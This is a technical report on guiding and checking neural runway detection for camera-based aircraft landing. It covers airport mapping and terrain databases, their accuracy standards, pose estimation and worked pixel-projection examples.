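# Using airport maps and terrain data to guide and check neural runway detection

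## How cameras find runways and what a map can add

Vision-based landing guides an aircraft to a runway with an onboard camera. Software finds the runway in each image and uses its apparent position and shape to work out where the aircraft is. Current systems find the runway with a neural network, a program that learns to recognise runways from thousands of example images instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The camera needs no ground transmitter or satellite signal, so it is attractive as a backup to systems that rely on either. But because the network learns from examples, it may do worse at airports that were not in its training images.

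Runways, however, do not move, and surveyors have measured their positions. An aircraft can carry runway coordinates in a database, along with a terrain model (a stored grid of ground heights). Where a designer brings these data into the detection process determines how much of the network's task they can take over and which of its mistakes they can expose.

### From image to pose

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, which has three stages. First, an object detector draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. Next, a second network locates keypoints inside the crop, typically the runway's four corners, whose real-world positions are known from a survey. The last stage matches the keypoints' positions in the image to their surveyed positions and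 computes the aircraft's pose, the six numbers that give its position and orientation. This calculation, called Perspective-n-Point (PnP), is geometry and needs no learning.

Errors in one step carry over into the next. A box that cuts off one end of the runway also cuts off corners, and Zouzou and colleagues warn that the pose estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. A box that is too large also makes the corners less accurate, because the software has to resize the crop.

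As the aircraft nears the threshold, the start of the part of the runway usable for landing, the two nearest corners leave the camera's view, so even a perfect detector can't find them. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, therefore trained a network to detect the runway and find its edges, centreline and corners in a single pass. On their test images, a network that predicted only corners found at least three well-placed features 71.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the network that predicted both corners and lines. Three features are the minimum for computing pose, but they don't guarantee a good one. Fritsch and colleagues did not compute pose, so the effect on landing accuracy is still unmeasured.

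### What the systems are for and where they stand

The established aid for automatic landing is the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio antennas near the runway whose signals mark the correct path, but most airports do not have one. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an undated post from Acubed, an Airbus research centre in California, reported that Airbus airliners used nearly 4,000 airports. Fewer than 1,000 of those had any ILS, and fewer than 100 had the most precise grade, which allows an aircraft to land and roll out with no pilot input.

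Aircraft and vehicles on the ground disturb the ILS signal, so during automatic landings controllers may have to keep areas around the antennas clear, which reduces the traffic a runway can handle. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for adding a camera. Another is that the newer alternatives to ILS rely on GNSS (satellite navigation systems such as GPS), which an attacker can jam or feed with false signals. A camera avoids both problems but has others, especially fog. The system described in the paper therefore passes each computed position, with an estimate of its uncertainty, to a filter that combines it with data from GNSS, ILS, inertial sensors and the radio altimeter.

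Airbus's current example is the Vision Landing Application, which it showed at VivaTech in Paris in June 2026 (SAE, *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits*, 2026). Airbus (2026) describes the aim as an "additional and independent positioning source" for airports without advanced ground equipment and places where GNSS is unavailable, and says the technology is "far from commercial certification". Matthieu Gallas, who leads autonomy work at Airbus, said much the same about certification in an interview with Wormald (*Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*).

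The Vision Landing Application follows a line of demonstrators that began in 2018 with ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing). The latest, Optimate, ended in the autumn of 2026 after three years and 500 hours of testing on the tarmac, according to *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026). That testing is more relevant to taxiing than to finding a runway from the air. Airbus's account of the application includes no accuracy figures, so the papers by its researchers are a better guide to what such a system can do.

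### Why the training airports matter

A network learns whatever separates runways from everything else in its training images. If the images come from only a few airports, that can include the colour of the local concrete, the pattern of the taxiways or the coastline beyond the far end, and the next airport may have none of these. The network's training-set geography is the set of airports and regions in its training images. Acubed's engineers faced this problem early, when they had only a few landings at Toulouse-Blagnac. In a post, Acubed warned that a network trained on a single runway will overfit, meaning that it will fit the particulars of that runway and fail at others. This was an engineer's expectation, and the post reports no test of it.

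Careful researchers now test at airports that were not used in training. Fritsch and colleagues trained on images from 95 airports, tuned on ten others and tested on a further ten. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, an open collection of synthetic runway images, divided 260 airports roughly in half to keep training and test airports separate. Scores from such a split measure performance at unfamiliar airports, but finding out how much unfamiliarity lowers performance also requires a matching test at familiar ones. Not every study reports this separation. Klushyn and colleagues, who have over a million real landing images, describe their split by percentages and do not mention keeping airports separate.

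In LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues also trained the same type of detector separately on pictures from five rendering tools. The version trained only on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane pictures and poorly on all the others. The test airports were new to every version, so the detector had learned to rely on the look of the images. Although this is evidence only about rendering, it makes the worry about place more credible.

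The direct remedy is more varied training images. Airbus flies its own light aircraft, a Beechcraft Baron 58, to gather landing data faster, as Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* describes. But no collection will cover every runway in every condition, and a network's own confidence is not a reliable warning of failure on unfamiliar images. Klushyn and colleagues' detector failed in several frames in fog at Charlotte, which was unlike anything in its training data, and its uncertainty estimates did not consistently reflect the failure.

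Maps already contain some of what a network would otherwise have to learn, most clearly the runway's location. Geometry alone can predict which pixels the runway should appear in, using its surveyed coordinates, the aircraft's estimated position and orientation, and the camera's properties. Acubed used this calculation to label training images automatically, with runway coordinates taken from satellite imagery. The same calculation can run in flight, and it doesn't depend on which airports the network trained on.

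The outline alone also can't reveal a runway's size. A runway 1,500 m long and 25 m wide makes exactly the same outline as one 3,000 m long and 50 m wide viewed from twice the distance and twice the height. Acubed's early network output distance directly, and on synthetic images it was usually accurate to within a few percent. It must have learned scale from its training runways, perhaps from typical widths or from painted markings of standard size, so its estimates would be wrong for an unusual runway. With a stored width, the system doesn't have to infer scale. Acubed expected that supplying known runway dimensions would improve performance across airports.

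The network still has to recognise the edge of the pavement in haze, at night or under snow, because surveyed coordinates don't describe how the runway looks in those conditions.

### A worked example

All the arithmetic that follows uses one runway, one camera and one approach. The runway is 3,000 m long and 50 m wide. The camera records 4000 × 3000 pixels through a 25 mm lens, and each pixel on its sensor is 3.4 µm across. The runway and camera come from *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to calculate how wrong a camera-based position could be without anyone noticing. The approach is an example made up for this report. The aircraft descends at 3° over flat ground towards a point 300 m past the threshold, so it is about 330 m up when it is 6 km from the threshold and about 16 m up as it crosses the threshold.

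It is convenient to express the focal length of the lens in pixels:

focal length = 25 mm ÷ 0.0034 mm ≈ 7,353 pixels

An object that faces the camera then covers a number of pixels given by

pixels ≈ 7,353 × (width in metres ÷ distance in metres)

The near end of a 50 m wide runway spans 61 pixels of a 4,000-pixel-wide image at 6 km, which is about where the Airbus and LARD image sets begin. At 1 km it spans 368 pixels. One pixel corresponds to about 0.8 m at 6 km and 0.14 m at 1 km.

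### Three uses of stored data

A designer can use stored runway data to predict where the runway will appear, to supply the dimensions for computing position, or to test a finished detection. The same data may serve all three purposes, but the effect of an error in the data depends on the stage at which the system uses them.

A map prior is a prediction of where the runway should appear in the image, based on stored data and the aircraft's estimated position. The software uses it before or during detection. When the aircraft is 6 km out, for example, the software might restrict the detector to a search window of 600 × 400 pixels around the predicted spot, which is 2% of the image. The detector then ignores everything outside the window, including roads and rivers that resemble runways. The prior can also identify the correct runway, which matters because airports with two or more runways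 handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

When the database supplies runway dimensions, they are used after the network has found the corners. Suppose the network places the two near corners 61 pixels apart. With a stored width of 50 m, the formula above gives a distance of 6 km. PnP extends this calculation to all the corners at once. Klushyn and colleagues use stored data in this way, with corner coordinates from aeronautical databases. Unlike detection, this step can't be done without the database, and any error in the stored dimensions affects the result directly. For example, a stored width 10% too small gives a distance 10% too short.

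A cross-check compares a finished detection with stored data or with another sensor, and accepts or rejects it. Suppose a taxiway runs parallel to the runway, 200 m to one side, and the detector outlines the taxiway. At 6 km, the outline lies about 245 pixels from the runway position predicted from the map. Either the detector has picked the wrong strip or the navigation is off by 200 m, and either way the system should not use the result as it stands. The map prior would not have excluded the taxiway, because it falls inside the 600-pixel search window.

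Another cross-check needs no navigation data. Four corners give eight measured coordinates, and pose has six unknowns, so two measurements are left over to test whether the corners fit the surveyed shape. Bruvik and colleagues start from this test. The residual is the mismatch that remains after fitting the best pose, and a large one suggests that at least one corner is in the wrong place.

Using the same map to guide the search and check the result weakens the check. If the search window were only 200 pixels wide and centred on the predicted position, every detection would pass a later check that it lies within 100 pixels of the prediction sideways. If the runway coordinates were wrong, the detector would search the wrong place and its result would still pass. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault corrupts two sources so that they agree but are both wrong. GNSS raises a similar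 problem. A detector that searches the whole image doesn't depend on satellites, but if a GNSS position determines where the search window goes, a false satellite signal moves the window, and the camera is no longer the independent source that Airbus wants it to be.

The uses also differ in how accurate the data must be. If a stored corner is 5 m too far to one side, the prediction at 6 km moves by 6 pixels, which is negligible in a 600-pixel window. At 1 km, the same error moves it by 37 pixels, a tenth of the runway's apparent width. That is far too much for computing position or for judging whether a detected corner is in the right place. Errors of this size are common. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners worldwide and found that its coordinates were usually a few metres off from their imagery, and sometimes more where an airport had repainted its markings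 or the imagery was misaligned. They had to recompute the corner coordinates separately for each image source before the labels were usable.

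## Choosing runway and terrain data

Several kinds of database hold runway coordinates, and most of them draw on the same official surveys. They differ in how much of the runway they describe, how many airports they include, what they cost and their guaranteed accuracy. The designer usually has to trade detail against coverage, because the most detailed source covers the fewest airports.

### The available sources

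An airport mapping database (AMDB) is a georeferenced digital map of an airport's runways, taxiways and other features. According to Esri's *Essential ArcGIS Aviation Airports vocabulary*, it stores each feature as a point, line or polygon with attributes such as surface type and runway slope. The runway is a polygon, so software can read its corners directly, and the same file contains the parallel taxiways that a detector might mistake for it. L3Harris, a US aerospace and defence company, offers up to 43 layers per airport. It derives them from satellite images aligned with surveyed points on the ground, according to its *Aerodrome Mapping Database (AMDB)* (2023). The layers come as shapefiles, a common map format, and some also come in the aviation formats AIXM and AMXM.

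AMDBs are mostly commercial products with limited coverage. The AMDB from Skywise, Airbus's data service, covers 700 airports, with priority given to its customers' airports and the largest and busiest ones. A less detailed Skywise product, which includes only runways and the taxiways leading on and off them, covers 2,300. Acubed counts nearly 4,000 airports used by Airbus airliners, so the full AMDB covers fewer than one in five. Large, busy airports are also the most likely to have an ILS already, so a camera would be most useful at the smaller, quieter airports where an AMDB is hardest to find.

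Each country publishes official runway coordinates in its aeronautical information publication (AIP), a handbook of its airports, routes and procedures. The AIP gives each runway's direction, length and width, the positions of its thresholds and ends, and the elevation of its thresholds. Many countries put it online for free. It lists points on the runway's centreline but not the runway's outline, so the designer has to construct the corners.

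Some countries also supply full mapping data. EUROCONTROL's *General requirements* notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency whose standards national rules follow, recommends this for airports in regular international use but does not require it. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, cautions against calling every such data set an AMDB, since that name implies compliance with a separate industry standard. European users can look for official data in the European SWIM Registry, a catalogue of aviation data services. One entry, *Quality of Data*, describes an airport map service whose source data must meet EU rules.

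Airliners already carry a navigation database in the flight management computer, which a runway detection system could reuse. Suppliers exchange this data in ARINC 424, an industry format of fixed-length text records. The runway record holds the designator (such as 09 or 27L), length, width, magnetic bearing, threshold position and elevation, and how far the threshold is displaced, if at all. The data covers airports with instrument procedures worldwide. Airlines normally buy it by subscription, although the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides US data in this format for free. For each landing direction, the runway record gives only one point, the threshold, whereas the AIP also lists the runway end. Neither gives the runway's outline. The navigation database's contents come largely from AIPs, so a match between the two is not evidence that the survey was correct.

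Researchers often use free coordinates instead. OurAirports, a volunteer-run database in the public domain, lists runway ends, dimensions and threshold displacements for airports worldwide. Other projects measure runway corners on satellite images, as Acubed did. Nobody guarantees these figures, and the errors of a few metres that Bougacha and colleagues found are probably typical. Such errors matter less for labelling training images, where a researcher can adjust the corners to fit each picture, than in flight, where the coordinates have to match the real runway.

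### The AMDB standard and its quality classes

RTCA, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publish the AMDB standard as two equivalent documents, DO-272 and ED-99. Both are at revision D, from autumn 2015. FAA (2026) still listed DO-272E as in progress in June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-44*, the web page of the responsible working group, gives June 2029 as the target for ED-99E.

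A supplier's claim of compliance means little without the revision letter. L3Harris, for example, cites DO-272/ED-99 without one. ICAO's own documents have cited different revisions. The eighth edition of its airport standards cited DO-272B and ED-99C for quality levels, while its data-management procedures cited DO-272D.

A claim of compliance with DO-272 should also state a quality class, because even a coarse database can comply. The industry standard has three classes, fine, medium and coarse, of which ICAO uses only fine and medium. EUROCONTROL says that ICAO's accuracy requirements mostly correspond to fine, and that data converted from a lower class may not meet them. The numerical limits for each class are in the standard, and EUROCAE's *User Requirement for Aerodrome Mapping Information* (2015) costs non-members €280. A purchase contract should state the class and the limit for runway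 features.

RTCA's *User Requirements for Aerodrome Mapping Information* (2015) lists surface movement, training, charting and planning as uses within its scope. ICAO adds synthetic vision, a computer-drawn view of the outside world, as a possible use. Neither body wrote the standard for landing by camera, so a map can meet it in full and still be too inaccurate for computing pose. The designer has to show that the map is accurate enough.

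### The accuracy that regulators require

ICAO's data catalogue sets the required quality of each data item, and national regulators reproduce it. The *Aeronautical Data Catalogue* (2024) from Malaysia's civil aviation authority, CAAM, has the same columns as the European version in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/938* (2022). The European figures for runways are as follows.

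| Item | Accuracy | Integrity class | Published resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold position | 1 m | Critical | 0.01 second of arc |
| Runway end position | 1 m | Critical | 0.01 second of arc |
| Centreline point position | 1 m | Critical | No figure |
| Centreline point elevation | 0.25 m | Critical | No figure |
| Threshold elevation, precision approach | 0.25 m | Critical | 0.1 m or 0.1 ft |
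| Threshold elevation, non-precision approach | 0.5 m | Essential | 1 m or 1 ft |
| Runway length | 1 m | Critical | 1 m or 1 ft |
| Runway width | 1 m | Essential | 1 m or 1 ft |
| Distance of displaced threshold | 1 m | Routine | No figure |
| True bearing | 0.01° | Routine | 0.01° |
| Runway outline | No figure | No figure | No figure |

A precision approach is one with accurate vertical as well as sideways guidance, such as an ILS provides.

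ICAO states its accuracy figures at 95% confidence. A survey could therefore comply even if one threshold in twenty were more than 1 m out, and ICAO states no limit on the size of those errors. This makes the figures a weak basis for a landing system, which has to bound rare errors as well as typical ones.

Integrity is a separate property, which for stored data means assurance that the value has not been lost or altered since it was originated. ICAO classifies data by the harm a corrupted value could do. Using a corrupted value has a high probability of putting the aircraft at severe risk of catastrophe if the data is critical, a low probability if it is essential, and a very low probability if it is routine.

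The resolution of a published coordinate is the size of one unit in its last digit. A hundredth of a second of latitude is about 0.3 m, which is fine enough for an accuracy of 1 m. But the same regulation lets charts show thresholds to the nearest whole second, or 31 m. Rounding alone could put a latitude copied from a chart 15 m out, so the coordinates should come from the AIP's text or data set.

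These requirements have a gap exactly where PnP needs data. The catalogue has no accuracy figure for the runway outline, nor for the painted markings, so there is no official figure for a corner. The designer can construct corners from items that do have one. Let A and B be the surveyed centre points of the two runway ends, in metres on a local flat grid, and let w be the width. If n is a horizontal arrow one metre long at right angles to the line from A to B, the corners are

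A ± (w ÷ 2) n and B ± (w ÷ 2) n

Each corner can be off by up to 1 m because of the sideways error in its centre point, and by up to another 0.5 m because of half the error in the width. The total is 1.5 m if both are at their limits in the same direction, or about 1.1 m if the two errors are independent and combine as a root sum of squares. The two end points are also a better guide to the runway's direction than its published bearing, because they are classed as critical data and the bearing is classed as routine, though a bearing error of 0.01° shifts the far end of a 3,000 m runway by only 0.5 m.

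The published width can differ from the width visible in the camera image because many runways have paved shoulders, which the catalogue lists separately. If the example runway, 50 m wide, had a 7.5 m shoulder on each side, the visible pavement would be 65 m across. If the network traced the outer edges of the shoulders and the system calculated distance from the published width, it would estimate 4.6 km when the true distance was 6 km. The designer has to decide which edges the network should find, label the training images accordingly and store the matching width.

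An AIP gives elevations above mean sea level, whereas GNSS uses heights above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth. Software has to add the difference, called the geoid undulation, to a runway's elevation before comparing it with a GNSS position. Around Paris, leaving it out would put the runway roughly 45 m too low. European rules require a geoid undulation value for each threshold, with the same accuracy as the elevation.

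### A supplier's accuracy claim

Skywise advertises an accuracy of at least 5 m for its AMDB, which is five times looser than the official requirement for a threshold. It gives no confidence level and no separate figure for runways. The thresholds may well be better than 5 m, since Skywise starts from official data and refines it with satellite imagery, but unless the company commits to a tighter figure, a designer should plan for 5 m. As the worked example showed, that is accurate enough to place a search window but too coarse for computing position in the last kilometre.

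Skywise holds European certification as a data supplier and says its production processes comply with DO-200B, a standard for handling data. Such approvals make it more likely that a customer receives what Skywise specified, but they don't change the specification, which is 5 m.

### The pavement end and the landing threshold

On many runways, the landing threshold is displaced some way along the pavement, often because of an obstacle under the approach. Aircraft may use the pavement before a displaced threshold for take-off but must not touch down there.

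Suppose the example runway has a threshold displaced by 300 m. The network finds the near corners of the pavement, and the software matches them to the threshold's coordinates. If the software calculates distance from the runway's width, it will place the aircraft 300 m further along the approach than it is. The aircraft should cross the threshold at a height of 16 m and aim for a point 300 m past it. Instead, it would reach the ground at the threshold and pass 16 m too low over whatever obstacle caused the displacement.

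It is easy to confuse the landing threshold with the end of the runway because databases differ in which one they record. An ARINC 424 runway record gives the position of the landing threshold, while OurAirports gives the end of the runway and lists the displacement separately. At a displaced threshold, both positions are correct but may be hundreds of metres apart.

The European catalogue defines the runway end in the direction of departure. For an aircraft landing on runway 09, heading east, the pavement therefore starts at the runway end listed for the opposite direction, 27. A designer could also find this point by measuring back from the threshold by the published displacement, but that distance is only routine data. The far corners are likewise at the far runway end, which may not coincide with the threshold for landings from the other direction because that threshold may also be displaced.

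### Terrain near the runway

The system can use stored terrain data to work out whether a hill hides the runway and what height a radio altimeter should read during the approach. The industry standard for terrain and obstacle data is DO-276/ED-98. Its current revision, C, dates from 2015, and EUROCAE plans to publish the next one in June 2029.

ICAO's terrain requirements become stricter near the runway. In the airport's surroundings, which ICAO calls Area 2, a terrain model needs a height about every 30 m, accurate to 3 m. Beside the runways and taxiways, in Area 3, it needs one about every 20 m, accurate to 0.5 m. Area 4 is a strip 900 m long before the threshold of runways equipped for landing in very low visibility. There the model needs a height about every 9 m, accurate to 1 m. The accuracy figures are at 90% confidence.

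Two free grids of terrain height cover most of the world with points about 30 m apart. The Space Shuttle's radar survey of 2000 (SRTM) covers 56° south to 60° north, and its specification allowed a height error of 16 m at 90% confidence. The European Union's Copernicus model is global, with a stated error of 4 m. Both come from radar, which partly measures treetops and roofs. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, notes in its guidance that "terrain" can mean bare earth or a higher surface, depending on how the supplier collected the data, so buyers should check which one a dataset records.

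In the example approach, the camera is 330 m up at 6 km from the threshold, so its line of sight to the threshold rises by 5.5 m for every 100 m back from the runway. A hill 2 km before the threshold would have to be 110 m high to hide it, and either free grid would show such a hill. At 200 m before the threshold, the line of sight is only 11 m up, which is less than the error SRTM's specification allows. SRTM is therefore of little use for finding such obstructions within about 300 m of the threshold, and Copernicus within about 75 m. Airports keep the straight approach clear of obstacles, so terrain is more likely to hide the runway while the aircraft is still turning towards it, or at an airport in a valley.

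Terrain grids are a poor source for the runway's height, because one point every 30 m mixes pavement with the grass beside it. The surveyed elevations along the centreline are accurate to 0.25 m and also capture the runway's slope. A 1% slope would raise the far end of a 3,000 m runway by 30 m.

### From survey to aircraft

How a coordinate reaches the aircraft determines which errors people will catch. For example, a hypothetical runway threshold might be at latitude 43° 37′ 12.34″ north.

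A surveyor measures the point and reports it in WGS-84, the coordinate system that GPS uses. EUROCONTROL's (2022) specification for originating aeronautical data covers this step and includes requirements for horizontal and vertical reference systems. The national authority then publishes the latitude in its AIP. A data provider collects AIPs from many countries and encodes the value in a database. Next, an avionics manufacturer or another integrator converts the database for specific equipment, and the airline loads it into the aircraft.

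Every handover can introduce an error into the value. If someone types 21.34 arcseconds instead of 12.34, the threshold moves 278 m. Rounding errors are harder to notice. 32-bit floating point, a common way of storing numbers in computers, can represent longitudes beyond 128° only in steps of about 1.7 m at the equator. Storing a threshold this way could add an error of up to 0.85 m, nearly as much as the whole survey allowance.

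The processing standard DO-200B, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-76A, is meant to prevent such damage. It requires each organisation to set requirements for the data's accuracy, resolution, assurance level, timeliness, completeness, traceability and format, and then to check its work under a quality management system. Avionics makers set many of these requirements. Avidyne's *Aeronautical Database Declarations*, for example, says the company imposes its own format and quality rules on outside suppliers. ICAO also requires error-detection codes to protect values in storage and transmission. These are short numbers calculated from the data, and they no longer match if the data change.

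Regulators approve a supplier's process for producing data and do not check each coordinate. FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) describes two kinds of acceptance letter. A Type 1 letter confirms that the supplier's process meets the standard, and a Type 2 letter also confirms that the data suit the equipment it lists. Suppliers also have continuing duties. For example, FAA's *AeroNavData Navigation Type 1 LOA* requires one navigation data company to report any defect that may affect safety. In Europe, EASA (2019) likewise certifies the organisation that produces a database, not the data.

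Suppose the surveyor mistook the end of the pavement for the threshold and reported a position 300 m from the true one. The authority publishes the wrong latitude, the provider copies it exactly, and the aircraft receives it. Every error-detection code matches, because the codes detect only changes to the number. The FAA states that DO-200B is not meant to ensure the quality of data that States originate. It asks suppliers to define validation methods, meaning checks that a value is correct, only for data from sources that are not authoritative, and a State's AIP is the authoritative source. EASA likewise accepts that an equipment maker does not always control how data originate, so approval of the equipment cannot fully cover the quality of the data.

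A supplier that compares the AIP with satellite images may notice the error anyway. In 2022, RTCA and EUROCAE published separate guidance on altering aeronautical data, as DO-394 and ED-302. But the FAA leaves final responsibility for suitable data with the end user.

RTCA has since revised the processing standard. Its *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2024) records the approval of DO-200C, which clarifies confusing requirements and adds an assurance level between the existing levels 2 and 3. EUROCAE's equivalent is ED-76B, which it corrected in December 2024. The FAA does not expect to finish updating its guidance to match until September 2027, so suppliers will keep citing DO-200B for some time.

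FAA sets the integrity requirement for airport map and terrain data when it approves the equipment, and it notes in its guidance that novel applications may need new policy. A database that FAA has accepted for a cockpit moving map would need a new justification before it could supply runway corners for a landing system.

### Matching the data to the use

In the table below, the accuracy needed for the first three uses and for terrain follows from the example runway and approach. The figure for corner coordinates is the tightest published requirement, but the system may need more accurate coordinates to meet its required landing accuracy.

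| Use | Fields needed | Accuracy needed | Suitable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search window | Positions and elevations of both runway ends, width | About 10 m | AIP, navigation database, AMDB, or open coordinates after checking |
| Runway identity | Designator, threshold position and true bearing of every runway at the airport | Tens of metres, as parallel runways can be little more than 200 m apart | AIP, navigation database or AMDB |
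| Width for scale | Runway width, shoulder width, and which edge the network finds | 0.5 m for a 1% error in distance; the official 1 m gives 2% | AIP, with an AMDB or imagery to confirm the visible edge |
| Corner coordinates for pose | Runway ends or thresholds, whichever the network finds; width or outline; elevation; geoid undulation | 1 m horizontally and 0.25 m vertically | Corners constructed from AIP data, or a fine-class AMDB |
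| Terrain masking | Ground heights between aircraft and runway, and whether they include trees and buildings | Well under the height of the line of sight: 5.5 m at 100 m before the threshold, 55 m at 1 km | DO-276/ED-98 data near the runway, public grids further out |

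## Predicting where the runway will appear in the image

A map prior relies on the same geometry that researchers use to label training images. For *LARD*, the predecessor of LARD 2.0, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) entered each runway's corners once and computed where they fell in every synthetic image. The camera poses were exact because the researchers' own software generated them. In flight, the pose is an estimate, and its errors determine how much of the image the detector still has to search.

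### From latitude and longitude to pixels

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Infrared-Inertial Navigation for Commercial Aircraft Precision Landing*, divide the calculation into five steps.

The first step converts a corner's latitude φ, longitude λ and height h into distances x, y and z from the centre of the Earth. Because the Earth is slightly flattened, it uses a radius of curvature R that varies with latitude:

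R = a ÷ √(1 − e² sin² φ)

x = (R + h) cos φ cos λ

y = (R + h) cos φ sin λ

z = (R (1 − e²) + h) sin φ

WGS-84 sets the equatorial radius, a, to 6,378,137 m and e², a measure of the flattening, to 0.00669438. *Attention in Geometry* (2026), which applies the conversion to recorded flights, gives the same formulas. The software needs 64-bit floating-point numbers for this conversion because the results can be millions of metres, where adjacent 32-bit numbers are half a metre apart.

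The second step subtracts the aircraft's own x, y and z to give Δx, Δy and Δz. It then turns these differences into metres north, east and down from the aircraft, whose latitude and longitude are φ₀ and λ₀:

north = −sin φ₀ cos λ₀ Δx − sin φ₀ sin λ₀ Δy + cos φ₀ Δz

east = −sin λ₀ Δx + cos λ₀ Δy

down = −cos φ₀ cos λ₀ Δx − cos φ₀ sin λ₀ Δy − sin φ₀ Δz

In the third step, the software rotates these into the aircraft's own axes, using heading ψ, then pitch θ (positive with the nose up), then roll ρ (positive with the right wing down):

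F₁ = north cos ψ + east sin ψ, and S₁ = east cos ψ − north sin ψ

F = F₁ cos θ − down sin θ, and D₁ = F₁ sin θ + down cos θ

S = S₁ cos ρ + D₁ sin ρ, and D = D₁ cos ρ − S₁ sin ρ

The corner is now F metres ahead of the aircraft, S metres to its right and D metres beneath it.

The fourth step moves from the aircraft to the camera, by subtracting the camera's position on the airframe and rotating through its mounting angles. For a camera that points straight ahead but tilts down by an angle δ, the rotation is:

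Z = F cos δ + D sin δ, X = S, and Y = D cos δ − F sin δ

Z is the distance along the camera's line of sight. The last step divides by it and multiplies by f, the focal length in pixels:

column = c₀ + f X ÷ Z, and row = r₀ + f Y ÷ Z

Here c₀ and r₀ are the column and row at the optical centre, and rows are numbered from the top down. The software must check that Z is positive before dividing, because a corner behind the camera would otherwise produce a believable but false position.

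These steps are easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues swap the names of latitude and longitude, and a programmer who followed their text would place Toulouse in Somalia. They also describe the aircraft's axes as forward, right and up in a right-handed system, but in such a system the third axis would point down. Errors in the rotations are harder to notice. Bougacha and colleagues found that yaw, pitch and roll affect one another when software applies them in succession. With 3° of pitch and 10° of roll, reversing the order of the two rotations moves a distant runway about 67 pixels sideways in the example camera's image.

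Heading must be the direction of the nose relative to true north. A GNSS receiver with one antenna gives the aircraft's track over the ground, which differs from heading in a crosswind. With 5° of drift, using track instead of heading would shift the prediction by 643 pixels.

### Which height to use

The h in the first step is height above the ellipsoid, so the software has to add the geoid undulation N to the published elevation H:

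h = H + N

N is negative where the sea-level surface lies below the ellipsoid. In the 48 contiguous US states, it ranges from −51.6 m to −7.2 m, according to *Now Available*, an archived notice about the US geoid model GEOID03.

*Significance of GUND*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes a chart for Mombasa airport (HKMO) that gives one threshold an elevation of 199.6 ft and a geoid undulation of −94.58 ft. The threshold is therefore 60.8 m above sea level but only 32.0 m above the ellipsoid. Software that compares a GNSS height with a published elevation has to account for this difference. One reply in the thread told pilots that the undulation was not really important to them and that they should follow the chart, which is reasonable advice for a pilot.

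If the software omits an N of −30 m, it places the runway 30 m too high. At 5 km from the threshold, the predicted near edge is then 44 pixels too high in the image and the far edge of a 3,000 m runway is 28 pixels too high, so the predicted runway is also too short from top to bottom.

A database might omit the undulation. EUROCONTROL's *Basic Data for Runway Direction (FATO Direction)* tells data suppliers to record it at a threshold "if appropriate", so software should treat an empty field as missing, not zero. Navigraph documents an airport mapping database that stores touchdown-zone elevation as orthometric height (height above sea level). The designer can also calculate N from a geoid model if the model matches the coordinates. The National Geodetic Survey's *USGG2012 GEOID12B technical information* recommends the USGG2012 model for WGS-84 but not for converting between the official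 US horizontal and vertical systems.

A barometric altimeter avoids the conversion because it indicates height above sea level. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) used one in their simulated aircraft after finding height estimates from the camera less reliable. But its reading depends on the local pressure setting. An error of 1 hPa in that setting changes the indicated height by about 8 m, which shifts the runway's predicted position in the image by about 12 pixels at a distance of 5 km.

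### Mounting, lens and timing

In the example camera, one degree of rotation moves the image by about 128 pixels. A 0.1° error in the camera's mounting angle therefore moves every prediction by about 13 pixels, at any distance. An error in the aircraft's measured heading or pitch has the same effect, so a single image isn't enough to tell the two apart.

The camera's position on the airframe matters less at long range. Ignoring a 3 m difference in height between the camera and the navigation system's reference point would shift the predicted runway position by 4 pixels at 5 km and 22 pixels at 1 km. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, a simulator for precision approaches, place the camera 0.5 m ahead of the aircraft's reference point and tilt it about 7° down. Shoouri and colleagues mount it on the tail. Zhang and colleagues measured the positions of the camera and navigation system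 with an electronic total station, a surveyor's tool, to find the offset between them.

Real lenses also bend the picture slightly. The usual correction multiplies X ÷ Z and Y ÷ Z by a factor that grows with distance from the optical centre:

factor = 1 + k₁ r² + k₂ r⁴, where r² = (X ÷ Z)² + (Y ÷ Z)²

Calibration with a checkerboard gives k₁, k₂ and two smaller terms for a lens that is not square to the sensor. If k₁ were −0.1 in the example camera, a point at the left or right edge of the image would move inwards by 15 pixels, while one 400 pixels from the centre would move by about a tenth of a pixel. Distortion therefore matters most when a crosswind makes the aircraft point away from the runway, which moves the runway towards the side of the image.

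Zhu and colleagues calibrated their virtual cameras in the same way as physical ones, with an average error of 0.54 pixels on the checkerboard. The calibration put the left camera's optical centre at column 963 of a 1,920-pixel image. Rendering software normally puts it in the middle, at about column 960, so the difference is probably calibration error. At their focal length of 960 pixels, 3 pixels is equivalent to 0.18° of heading. A small average error on the checkerboard therefore doesn't guarantee that the camera's direction is equally accurate.

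The pose must also match the moment of exposure. Zhang and colleagues recorded 24 images and 100 inertial measurements per second, each with a time stamp. If software paired an image with the pose from one frame earlier, the pose would be 42 milliseconds old. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s moves only 3 m in that time, which barely affects the prediction 5 km from the runway. But if its nose were swinging at 3° per second, the prediction would be 16 pixels off. Interpolating between the inertial measurements on either side of the exposure removes most of this error.

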